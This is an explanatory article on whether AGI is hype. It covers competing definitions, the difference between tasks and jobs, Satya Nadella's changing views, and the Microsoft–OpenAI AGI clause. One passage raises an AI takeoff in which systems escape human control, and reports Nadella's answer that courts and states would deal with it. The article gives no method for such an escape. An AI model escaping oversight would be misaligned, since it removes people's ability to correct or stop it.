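# Is AGI Hype? The Dispute over Whether AI Will Replace Most Human Tasks

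## What do people mean by AGI, and by calling it hype?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, such as reading, writing, calculating, planning and deciding. Several large companies are trying to build it. People disagree about how near it is, whether present methods can produce it, and whether the term means anything definite. Much of that disagreement appears in *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview in which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive whether there would ever be something that "automates all cognitive labor, like anything anybody can do on a computer". Nadella replied that he had a problem with how people define AGI, because "cognitive labor is not a static thing". He argued that if AI sorts a person's email, that person moves on to reviewing what the AI has drafted, which is cognitive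 labor too. Patel asked whether AI would get to that second kind of work, and Nadella said that it may, but that there will then be a third kind.

Nadella's objection works against a definition that lists today's tasks, because the list will change. It works less well against Patel's wording, because people also do the new work of supervising AI systems on a computer, and an AI that could do "anything" people do on a computer could do that too.

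AI has changed a good deal since that conversation. By December 2026 the leading systems work as agents, which use tools such as a browser or code to carry out many steps towards a goal. According to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, operates spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs much as a person does. The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) relays the company's account that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it.

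### Three definitions and one system

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Three later definitions matter most here.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The Charter leaves open whether physical work counts.

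Patel's definition in the Nadella interview covers anything a person can do on a computer, but he has used others. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, he put the "ultimate" threshold at about 98% of jobs, done at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as by a human. For near-term debates he prefers a threshold of 95% of white-collar work, because robotics is moving more slowly.

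Google DeepMind's researchers chose a scale over a single line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", grade a system on two separate dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle, either narrow or general. Performance is how well it does them compared with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
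| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

A system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. It must be able to learn new skills but need not perform physical tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go, counts as exceptional but narrow. ChatGPT in 2023 counted as general but only emerging. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also placed the systems of about 2024 at the emerging level in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They objected that two grades of generality are too few and proposed five, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

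The same machine can count as AGI under some of these definitions but not others. Suppose an AI matched the median professional at nearly every desk job. On DeepMind's scale it would be a Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits many older definitions. It would miss OpenAI's threshold, which requires outperforming people and which Morris and colleagues place two levels higher, at Exceptional. It would probably pass Patel's 95% test if it were also quick and cheap. It would fail his stricter test, "anything anybody can do", because the better half of each profession could still do things it could not.

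GPT-6 Astra is a real example of this problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI's own figures are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes as closer to real office processes.

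Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. It falls short of Patel's strict wording if some person can do even a few of the computer tasks it failed. The office scores give little support to the claim that it outperforms people at most valuable work, though they don't show that it is worse than human workers, who would also fail some of those tasks. Astra is hard to place on DeepMind's scale because these scores count completed tasks, while the scale uses percentiles of skilled adults. Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it came with the first large language models, the systems trained on text that underlie chatbots, because they were general even when they were not very good.

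### Tasks, occupations and actual use

A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can judge. An occupation is a whole job, made up of many tasks and the responsibility for them. People in this debate often quote percentages of one as if they were percentages of the other.

| Part of the week | Hours | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering and reconciling transactions | 14 | Yes |
| Drafting accounts and tax returns | 10 | Yes |
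| Looking up rules | 4 | Yes |
| Routine messages to clients | 4 | Yes |
| Settling doubtful cases with clients | 5 | No |
| Final review and signature | 3 | No |

AI can do 32 of the accountant's 40 hours of work, or 80%, but that doesn't make 80% of accountants redundant, because somebody has to check the AI's work. If checking takes eight hours, the accountant now spends 16 hours on what used to take 40, and can serve two and a half times as many clients. A firm with five accountants would need only two if it gained no clients, but it might keep all five if it cut its prices and won enough new business. The 80% figure alone isn't enough to predict which will happen, though it does imply that the job will change a great deal if the firm uses the AI.

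The remaining eight hours consist of bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot yet do and which limit everything that depends on them. Some may stay with people for reasons unrelated to skill. Nadella told Patel that nobody can deploy such systems today unless a human accepts liability for them. Others depend on what an employee learns on the job. Patel (2025) wrote that Claude 4 Opus, then a leading model, could rewrite his podcast transcripts, but he still hired a person because he could not teach the model his preferences over time. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though AI would automate many tasks.

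The definitions also differ on whether AI must be able to take over whole occupations. If AI outperformed people at 80% of the work in every occupation, it would meet OpenAI's threshold of "most" work but could not take over any occupation entirely. Patel's strict version requires AI to be able to do all of the work, at least in jobs done on a computer.

Capability is what a system can do when somebody tries it, and deployment is its use in firms and institutions. The accountant's AI may manage all 32 hours in a trial but none in practice, because the firm has not connected it to the ledgers or a client's contract forbids its use. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by capability alone, since otherwise a change in the law could change whether a machine counts as intelligent. They find OpenAI's definition awkward because a system that nobody uses produces no economic value.

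Nadella expects deployment to be slow because companies must change how they work to benefit from a new tool. Large companies once compiled their forecasts from faxes and office memos, he said, and spreadsheets sped this up only when people changed the whole procedure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in August 2026 that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business immediately in 2023. It did not, he said, because the economy has great inertia and people keep buying the same products and working in the same ways, according to 虎嗅's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026).

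### Five claims inside "AGI is hype"

People who call AGI hype may mean any of five things, and someone can believe one and reject the others. Patel (2025), for example, called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks AGI is further off than its most enthusiastic promoters expect, but that it will change a great deal when it comes.

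1. **The term is too vague to use.** The evidence to look for is whether informed people reach different verdicts on the same system, and with Astra they did. Brockman told Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus and hides disagreements about values, including whether economic value should be the measure at all. They want researchers to name specific goals instead. DeepMind's researchers would rather repair the term, and Burnell and colleagues propose scoring systems against a sample of adults on ten mental faculties. The vagueness had practical consequences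 too: until April 2026 a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI turned on AGI, and its test for AGI changed over the years, as Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, documents. Still, this complaint has most force against bare announcements. A forecast that AI will be able to do 95% of white-collar work by a stated year may be wrong, but it is not especially vague.

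2. **Companies declare milestones they have not reached.** Nadella called such declarations by his own industry "nonsensical benchmark hacking", a benchmark being a fixed set of problems for scoring AI systems. To check a declaration, one needs the company's definition and results from outsiders, including the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize runs, puts an AI into unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Both results are genuine, and the higher one may be closer to how customers use the product. ARC Prize itself warned against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Brockman was also more careful than his slogan: Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing"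 and saying only that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun.

3. **AGI is far off.** This is a claim about dates, so the relevant evidence is the pace of progress, the record of earlier forecasts and the list of things AI still cannot do. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was still a decade away. Among the things he found missing in agents were sufficient intelligence, the ability to use a computer and continual learning, meaning learning from experience after training as an employee does, as Willison (2025) records. Less than a year later OpenAI was selling Astra on its computer use, so part of that list aged quickly. What remains is harder to measure. Wiblin counts the gap between clean, well-specified tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

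4. **AGI is impossible with current methods.** On this view more computing power and data will not be enough, however long people wait. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people": they carry less over from what they have learned to what is new. Brockman took the opposite position in spring 2026, telling Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models are "going to go to AGI". High scores on familiar kinds of problem do little to settle this, because training may have covered them. Unfamiliar problems tell more, and there Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. That counts against Sutskever's view, though only for small artificial environments. The best evidence in his favor would be a type of failure that persists from one generation of models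 to the next while everything else improves.

5. **AGI would change less than its promoters promise.** This could be true even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that generality alone does not transform a society; a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to further inventions. Nadella's preferred benchmark, a world economy growing at 10% a year, belongs here, and so do figures for productivity, wages and employment. For now such figures are weak evidence either way. Slow growth is what one would expect if AI had little to offer, and also if it had a great deal to offer and most firms had not yet reorganized to use it. Firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI are a better place to look, since small gains there would be difficult to blame on slow adoption.

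## What have Microsoft's leaders said about AGI?

Microsoft researchers made one of the first prominent claims that AGI was beginning to emerge. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on experiments with an early version of the model. They tested it on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as the ability to reason, plan, think abstractly and learn from experience, without mentioning jobs or economic value. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 fell short even of that standard, because it planned poorly and could not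 keep learning after its training.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was far more cautious that November, shortly after OpenAI had fired and rehired Sam Altman. According to Reuters, he told reporters that there was no chance of AGI in the next 12 months and that it would take "years, if not many decades". He was making one of the five claims inside "AGI is hype", that AGI is far off. But Smith meant computers more powerful than people, a much higher bar than an early, incomplete version of general intelligence, so he and Bubeck could both have been right about GPT-4.

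Satya Nadella has said much more on the subject than either of them, and his position is harder to pin down.

### Nadella's arguments in February 2025

Nadella complained about "AGI hype" while answering a question about revenue. Patel had pointed out that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would reach $130 billion in about four years if the trend continued, and asked what the company would do with so much machine intelligence. Nadella replied that GDP growth had to come first. Developed countries were growing at about 2%, he said, and anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect growth to match. He gave several figures for that growth in one answer, mentioning 10%, 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world before settling on "the world growing at 10%".

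He made six separate arguments during the interview, and they support different claims.

| Argument | Nadella's reason | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not announce AGI themselves | Such milestones are "benchmark hacking" | Companies declare milestones they have not reached |
| Growth is the test | A new industrial revolution ought to show up in GDP | AGI would change less than promised, unless growth appears |
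| Cognitive labor changes as tools do | When AI takes over one kind of work, people move to another | The term is too vague; AGI would change less |
| Process change is slow | Firms must reorganize their work first | AGI would change less, at least for some years |
| Somebody must be legally liable | No society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse | AGI would change less until the law adapts |
| No single model takes the whole market | Corporate buyers want several suppliers | AGI would concentrate less wealth and power than promised |

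Most of these arguments concern what happens once a capable system exists. None gives a date for AGI or implies that current methods cannot produce it.

Nadella applied the liability argument even to an AI takeoff, in which AI systems improve very rapidly and may escape human control. He said that before takeoff becomes a real problem, "the real problem will be in the courts". Patel objected that one of the world's many societies might have more permissive laws. Nadella answered that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states and criminals. He did not explain why other countries would notice a takeoff early enough to stop it.

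Nadella based his market argument on his own career. When Microsoft entered cloud computing, which means renting out computers over the internet, investors told him that Amazon had already won. But competing with Oracle and IBM had taught him that corporate buyers would not tolerate a single winner. He expected the same with AI models, with open-source models as a further check, and he thought governments would step in if the technology proved as powerful as people say. He made an exception for some consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Patel then raised a harder case, in which a company with AGI uses it to build better AI and so stays ahead. Nadella replied mainly that large-scale computing takes know-how that rivals find hard to copy, and that he likes big markets with room for a couple of winners, but this doesn't address an AI that helps to improve itself.

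Patel also asked why Microsoft was spending about $80 billion on computing capacity and not $800 billion, if 10% growth would add about $10 trillion to the world economy every year. Nadella accepted the reasoning but wanted capacity to grow roughly in line with demand. He expected other companies to build too much and looked forward to leasing from them at lower prices in 2027 and 2028. This seems unlike the plan of someone who expected 10% growth within a few years, although a cautious executive might have hedged the same way.

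### Did Nadella deny that AGI would happen?

Gizmodo reported that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella had said he didn't believe in AGI, and the show notes for his interview with Dwarkesh Patel advertised an explanation of "why he doesn't believe in AGI". The transcript contains no such denial, and Nadella's reply that AI "may" reach the next kind of work suggests he hasn't ruled AGI out.

Nadella avoided the question at other points. Patel read him a line from Nadella's 2017 book about "birthing a new species" whose intelligence may have no upper limits, and asked whether superhuman intelligence would arrive during his time as chief executive. Nadella talked about trust and the law without answering yes or no. When Patel asked whether an AI could ever have the judgment to be a useful adviser on Microsoft's board, Nadella described a program that keeps meetings on topic.

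Nadella did reject the idea that people will run out of cognitive labor. This comes close to denying AGI under Patel's strictest definition, which covers all computer work, because people would always have moved on to something that AI could not yet do. It does not deny AGI under OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to do only most of the valuable work. The headline was therefore wrong about what he said, but it was a fair inference from Patel's definition.

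The same thing happened after Nadella's second interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, in November 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, pointed to an exchange about continual learning. Patel asked Nadella to suppose that models reach human level and that copies of one model learn on the job throughout the economy and pool what they learn. He asked whether the company that owned that model would pull ahead of everyone else. Nadella agreed that if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop". He thought this unlikely because customers already used several models and no model would gain such an advantage in every field and country at once. He doubted that one model would dominate but did not dispute that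 models could reach human level.

Much of the interview suggests that Nadella does not think AGI is a fantasy. He said that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution and that Microsoft would build "a world-class superintelligence team", superintelligence being AI well beyond human ability. He was optimistic that scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from more computing power and data, would continue to hold. But he also said the company would need "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" on the way to superintelligence. This is the closest he came to claiming that AGI is impossible with current methods, and it is a mild version of that claim, since he expected the breakthroughs to come and was hiring people to look for them.

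He also described two ways in which offices might use AI. In one, a person directs a set of AI assistants and receives all their results. In the other, a company gives an AI agent its own computer and the agent works "fully autonomously". He expected Microsoft to shift from selling tools to people towards selling infrastructure for agents, and to charge per agent as well as per user. In February he had stressed that even the most powerful AI would work with authority delegated by a human. An agent could work autonomously on those terms if a human authorized it and answered for it without doing the work. An office like that might need far fewer people, which he had not addressed in February when he spoke about new kinds of cognitive labor.

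In Patel's summary of Nadella's outlook, progress is slow and uneven in the short term, but in the long term the people who talk about AGI are correct and "Sam will be right, eventually", meaning Sam Altman. Nadella neither accepted nor corrected this summary, and instead discussed how to invest under such uncertainty. He said a company should treat computing power for research as a research expense, scale it steadily, and let demand determine the rest.

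### What changed by December 2026

At a meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona in March 2025, Nadella again wanted to measure AI's success by global economic growth, according to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*. In June 2026 he told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (2026) that if companies boast about their models while the economy grows at 2%, "this is not going to end well". CEOInterviews' summary of the interview, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), lists 10% growth as his benchmark for AGI, sixteen months after he first proposed it.

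He does not seem to expect AI to pass the test soon. In the November 2025 interview he said that growth from the Industrial Revolution became visible only after the technology had been spreading through the economy for about 70 years. He hoped that with AI the whole process might take only 20 or 25 years. On that schedule AGI could exist for a long time before it passed his test.

In 2025 he attributed the missing growth mostly to habits and procedures inside firms, but by mid-2026 he was also talking about cost. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer too* quotes him as saying that the marginal cost of better productivity "has to match the marginal cost of the token". In other words, a firm gains nothing by spending an extra dollar on AI if that saves less than a dollar's worth of work. He said that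 using the most powerful model for every task, which he called "token-maxing", would not produce real growth, though he admitted that he did it too.

Nadella developed this view in an essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (December 6, 2026). The first frontier is what AI can do at its limit, and the second is what firms can achieve with it and at what cost. He thinks the race on the second is only beginning. "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it," he wrote. He borrowed from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that there is an optimal amount of information to search for, because each further search has a cost and tends to yield less. Nadella wants firms to buy intelligence the same way, by asking how much of it a task is worth.

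He argued that many well-defined business tasks do not need a very capable model. Some need only a "decision engine", a small program that chooses among fixed options in milliseconds. For much everyday office work, he said, "the models are already plenty capable", and automating a routine procedure does not require a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. His main example was a system that the consumer goods company Unilever built with Microsoft to process trade claims. Unilever began with one of the most advanced models and used it to build a benchmark and collect data. It then tuned cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, until they did about as well.

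Of everything Nadella has said, this most directly supports the claim that AGI would change less than its promoters promise, because a better model adds little to a task that today's models already handle. But the support is limited, since Unilever's system covers one narrow procedure and Nadella gave no figures for it. Astra's weak results on AutomationBench also suggest that many office processes are still too difficult for the best models, so better models would help there. Nadella went on to write that cheaper intelligence would let firms rethink procedures designed around the limits of human time and attention. He expects big changes, but more from cheap, well-organized AI than from the next major improvement in ability.

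Nadella's views changed most on market power. In February 2025 he said of a winner-take-all outcome, "I just don't see it". In a June 2026 essay, quoted in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026), he warned against a world in which every company gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He added that there was "no societal permission" for a future that hollows out entire industries. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*, reports that he compared the moment to the early years of globalization.

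By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who takes the arrival of AGI and its consequences seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces The Verge's report of the conversation. Nadella applied the label only to the economy. He argued, roughly, that intelligence may have network effects, so that a model improves as more people use it, and that a model with access to a firm's work can learn to do that work. If this happened everywhere, employees' skills would lose their separate value, or in his words human capital would collapse into "token capital", and firms would have little reason to exist. "The model has no limits," he said, adding that it could become a healthcare or financial services company, or even take over the government.

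Patel had put this scenario to Nadella a year earlier, and Nadella had judged it unlikely. He still gave it no probability or date, and he described it in conditional terms. But the scenario assumes that AI can do the work of whole industries, and he now treated that as a serious possibility.

His remarks about workers shifted in the same direction. In February 2025 he sounded confident that new kinds of work would appear, and asked Patel, "why are we worried that all cognitive labor will go away?" He said then that a democracy cannot function with a return on capital and none on labor, but he thought society would not let companies deploy AI on such terms. By November 2026 he sounded worried about what would happen if new work did not appear. He described an economy with "only capital" and "no labor" as a place where things might actually be heading, and said that nobody could win an election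 in it. He still saw possible new work for programmers. The Decoder reports that he expects them to oversee hundreds or thousands of agents, using a new skill he calls "cognitive coverage", a deep understanding of code that agents wrote.

Nadella would have had commercial reasons to give this warning whether or not it is true. His remedy in the June essay is for each firm to combine its employees' knowledge with AI in learning loops that do not depend on any one model. Battelle notes that this would conveniently lead firms to rely on companies like Microsoft. The December essay offers much the same remedy, in which a firm runs routine work on its own small models, so that it keeps control of its knowledge and a dominant model has less to learn from.

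He also changed his mind about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. In October 2026 he told the podcast 20VC that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale, according to *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026). In the December essay he called the debate over how fast to develop AI "the right debate to have", and he would have little reason to welcome a debate about slowing AI down if he thought it was mostly hype.

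### Does Mustafa Suleyman contradict him?

In September 2026, Nadella called the AI industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people want to see benefits. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, contrasted the remark with statements from Microsoft's own AI leaders, who he thought were still talking about science-fiction futures. Their head is Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who has run Microsoft AI since 2024.

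In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. If AGI means AI that can do most office tasks, his forecast contradicts the claim that AGI is far off. It is also hard to reconcile with Smith's "years, if not many decades", though Smith was speaking more than two years earlier and had a higher standard for AGI in mind.

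Suleyman's forecast is consistent with Nadella's view of the tasks themselves. Nadella told Patel in February 2025 that AI could probably automate the knowledge work of today, and he asked people not to confuse knowledge work with the knowledge worker. Suleyman's forecast is about the work, so it could come true for an accountant who still has a job but whose AI does most of the week's work. Nadella would say that the accountant had moved on to a higher level of cognitive labor.

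How far Suleyman and Nadella disagree depends on what Suleyman meant by "automate". If he meant that AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks by August 2027, Nadella's statement that models are already capable enough for much office work supports him. If he meant that firms will have handed those tasks over to AI by then, the two men disagree sharply, because Nadella expects the handover to be slow and hoped to see it completed in 20 or 25 years, not 18 months. Suleyman's wording suits the second meaning better, since a task that an employee still does by hand has not been fully automated, even if an AI could do it.

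Suleyman and Nadella also differ in tone. Suleyman has called AI a "new species". When Patel put the phrase to Nadella, he acknowledged that Suleyman used it and said that people had to be able to trust AI before anyone claimed it was "something as big as a species". Yet Nadella is funding Suleyman's ambitions. When Nadella announced the superintelligence team in November 2025, the first person he named was Suleyman. Spending heavily on AGI research doesn't contradict Nadella's objection in February 2025, which was to companies that declare success on their own terms.

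According to the Verge report that Slashdot reproduces, Suleyman has more recently argued in public that companies should not give models rights or treat them as though they might have moral status, and he regards Anthropic's willingness to do so as dangerous. Nadella said he follows Suleyman's view and doesn't think models such as Anthropic's Claude are conscious, but that he was not "dogmatic about it". These views have no bearing on the February forecast, because a system could do every task in an office without being conscious.

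Suppose that by August 2027 AI can complete most white-collar tasks in trials, but most firms still give those tasks to people and the world economy is growing at its usual rate. Suleyman would be right about capability but wrong about deployment. Nadella would be right that reorganization is slow, and he could still say that, by his own benchmark, nobody had reached AGI.

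## Did Microsoft have a financial stake in whether AGI had arrived?

Until at least April 2026, Microsoft had a financial stake in whether AGI had arrived. Its contract with OpenAI contained an "AGI clause" that tied some of Microsoft's rights, and later some of its income, to whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Nadella complained of AGI hype in February 2025, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from the future models its AI products would need. OpenAI had reasons to favor such a declaration, and both companies' incentives changed each time they renegotiated.

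### From "pre-AGI" technology to a profit test

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not cover AGI itself, and Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

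In the announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and do so in more fields than any one person. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI differently. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reproduces an item from The Verge that gives the contract's definition in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter. That test is probably easier to pass, since a system could outperform people at most valuable work without being a world expert in anything.

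OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Nadella testified in May 2026 that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison says all its commercial rights would have become void. OpenAI's wording excludes only the AGI system, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models. According to The Decoder, an unnamed source told The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. If so, it is hard to see why Microsoft pushed so strongly in 2025 for access after AGI.

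In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies reportedly added a second test, "sufficient AGI". Public knowledge of this test comes mainly from the press. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits OpenAI's investors could claim. The Information put that total at about $100 billion, of which Microsoft's share was then $92 billion. The AI only had to be capable of earning the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this.

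The reports disagree about whether the profit test replaced the original one. In the version Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, treats the profit test as an additional option, which would have left the board free to use the Charter's definition. Microsoft was much better protected under the first reading.

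Evidence from the trial supports the $92 billion figure. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* reports that Brad Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo in January 2023 projecting a return of that size on a total investment of $13 billion. The $92 billion was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so two increases would take it above $130 billion.

The profit test made commercial sense because Microsoft would give up its exclusive rights only once its investment looked able to pay the maximum return. But it was a poor test of AGI, because OpenAI could have passed it with a very popular chatbot that replaced hardly any workers. An AI that could do every office job might also fail it if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

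### The quarrel of 2025

By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's approval. Landymore, summarizing reports by the Wall Street Journal and others, writes that OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion in funding if the restructuring failed. Microsoft would not agree unless it kept access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Altman thought OpenAI could soon declare AGI. OpenAI executives had discussed doing so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft worried that OpenAI might make the declaration in bad faith. It could have sued, but the case might have taken a long time. Some Microsoft executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, and the company had accepted it in 2019 only because it was so far behind in AI.

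Nadella's complaint about companies announcing AGI themselves came in the middle of this, and Landymore reports that it stunned some OpenAI officials. Microsoft had little reason to welcome AGI under the terms then in force, because a declaration threatened its access to new models and its returns from OpenAI were capped. The Journal also reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own until 2030. The companies' announcement that October supports this, since they said in it that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently.

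Still, Nadella had a point. Under the contract, AGI meant a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Programming is only one occupation, so a superb coding agent would not have met that definition by itself. This follows from the contract's wording, whatever Altman believed or Nadella wanted.

### How the companies removed the clause

On October 28, 2025 the companies announced new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Three things still depended on the answer:

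- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host the service through which other firms build on OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called the panel a win for Microsoft, because previously OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had arrived. But TechRadar pointed out that the companies had not explained who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would reach a verdict.

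The same deal also gave Microsoft reasons to hope for AGI. Microsoft now held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and Nadella later testified that the cap on its returns was gone. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $10 billion and paid Microsoft the 20% share that The Information reported, verified AGI would cost Microsoft $2 billion a year in lost payments. But if the news also raised OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft's stake would gain $13.5 billion. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights, which are harder to price, so it isn't clear whether it would have gained or lost money overall.

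About two weeks after the deal, Nadella told Patel that the new agreement allowed Microsoft to be "very, very clear" about building a superintelligence team. He may therefore have said little about AGI before then partly because Microsoft had agreed by contract not to pursue it.

On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal still stood. They said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed, but they did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

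Two months later, on April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. The Verge, in a report that TechYes reproduces, and Willison both concluded that the AGI clause was dead, though the companies did not describe the change that way. Their announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel may in principle still have a role there.

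The table shows what each company stood to gain at each stage.

| Terms | If OpenAI reached AGI | If it did not | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI kept control of its most valuable technology | Microsoft could license new models; OpenAI earned money for research | Companies and trial evidence |
| 2023 | OpenAI could end Microsoft's exclusive rights and sell through other clouds | Microsoft kept its exclusive rights; OpenAI kept its main backer | Mostly press reports |
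| October 2025 | OpenAI stopped sharing revenue; Microsoft's stake might rise in value | Microsoft kept its exclusive rights and its share of revenue | Companies |
| April 2026 | Payments and model licenses stay the same | Payments and model licenses stay the same | Companies |

Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came in September 2026, after the term "AGI" had lost most of its contractual force. A formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board two years earlier might have led to a lawsuit.

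### Who gains from early dates?

AI laboratories that raise money on the promise of AGI have the opposite interest. In November 2025 Patel asked Nadella whether he believed the labs' projections of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028. Nadella replied that an independent lab has to "put some numbers out there" to raise money for its computing bills. Labs have a similar incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because an investor who expects AI to do most office work within three years will pay more for a share of a lab than one who expects a better search engine. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so it depended heavily on investors' expectations.

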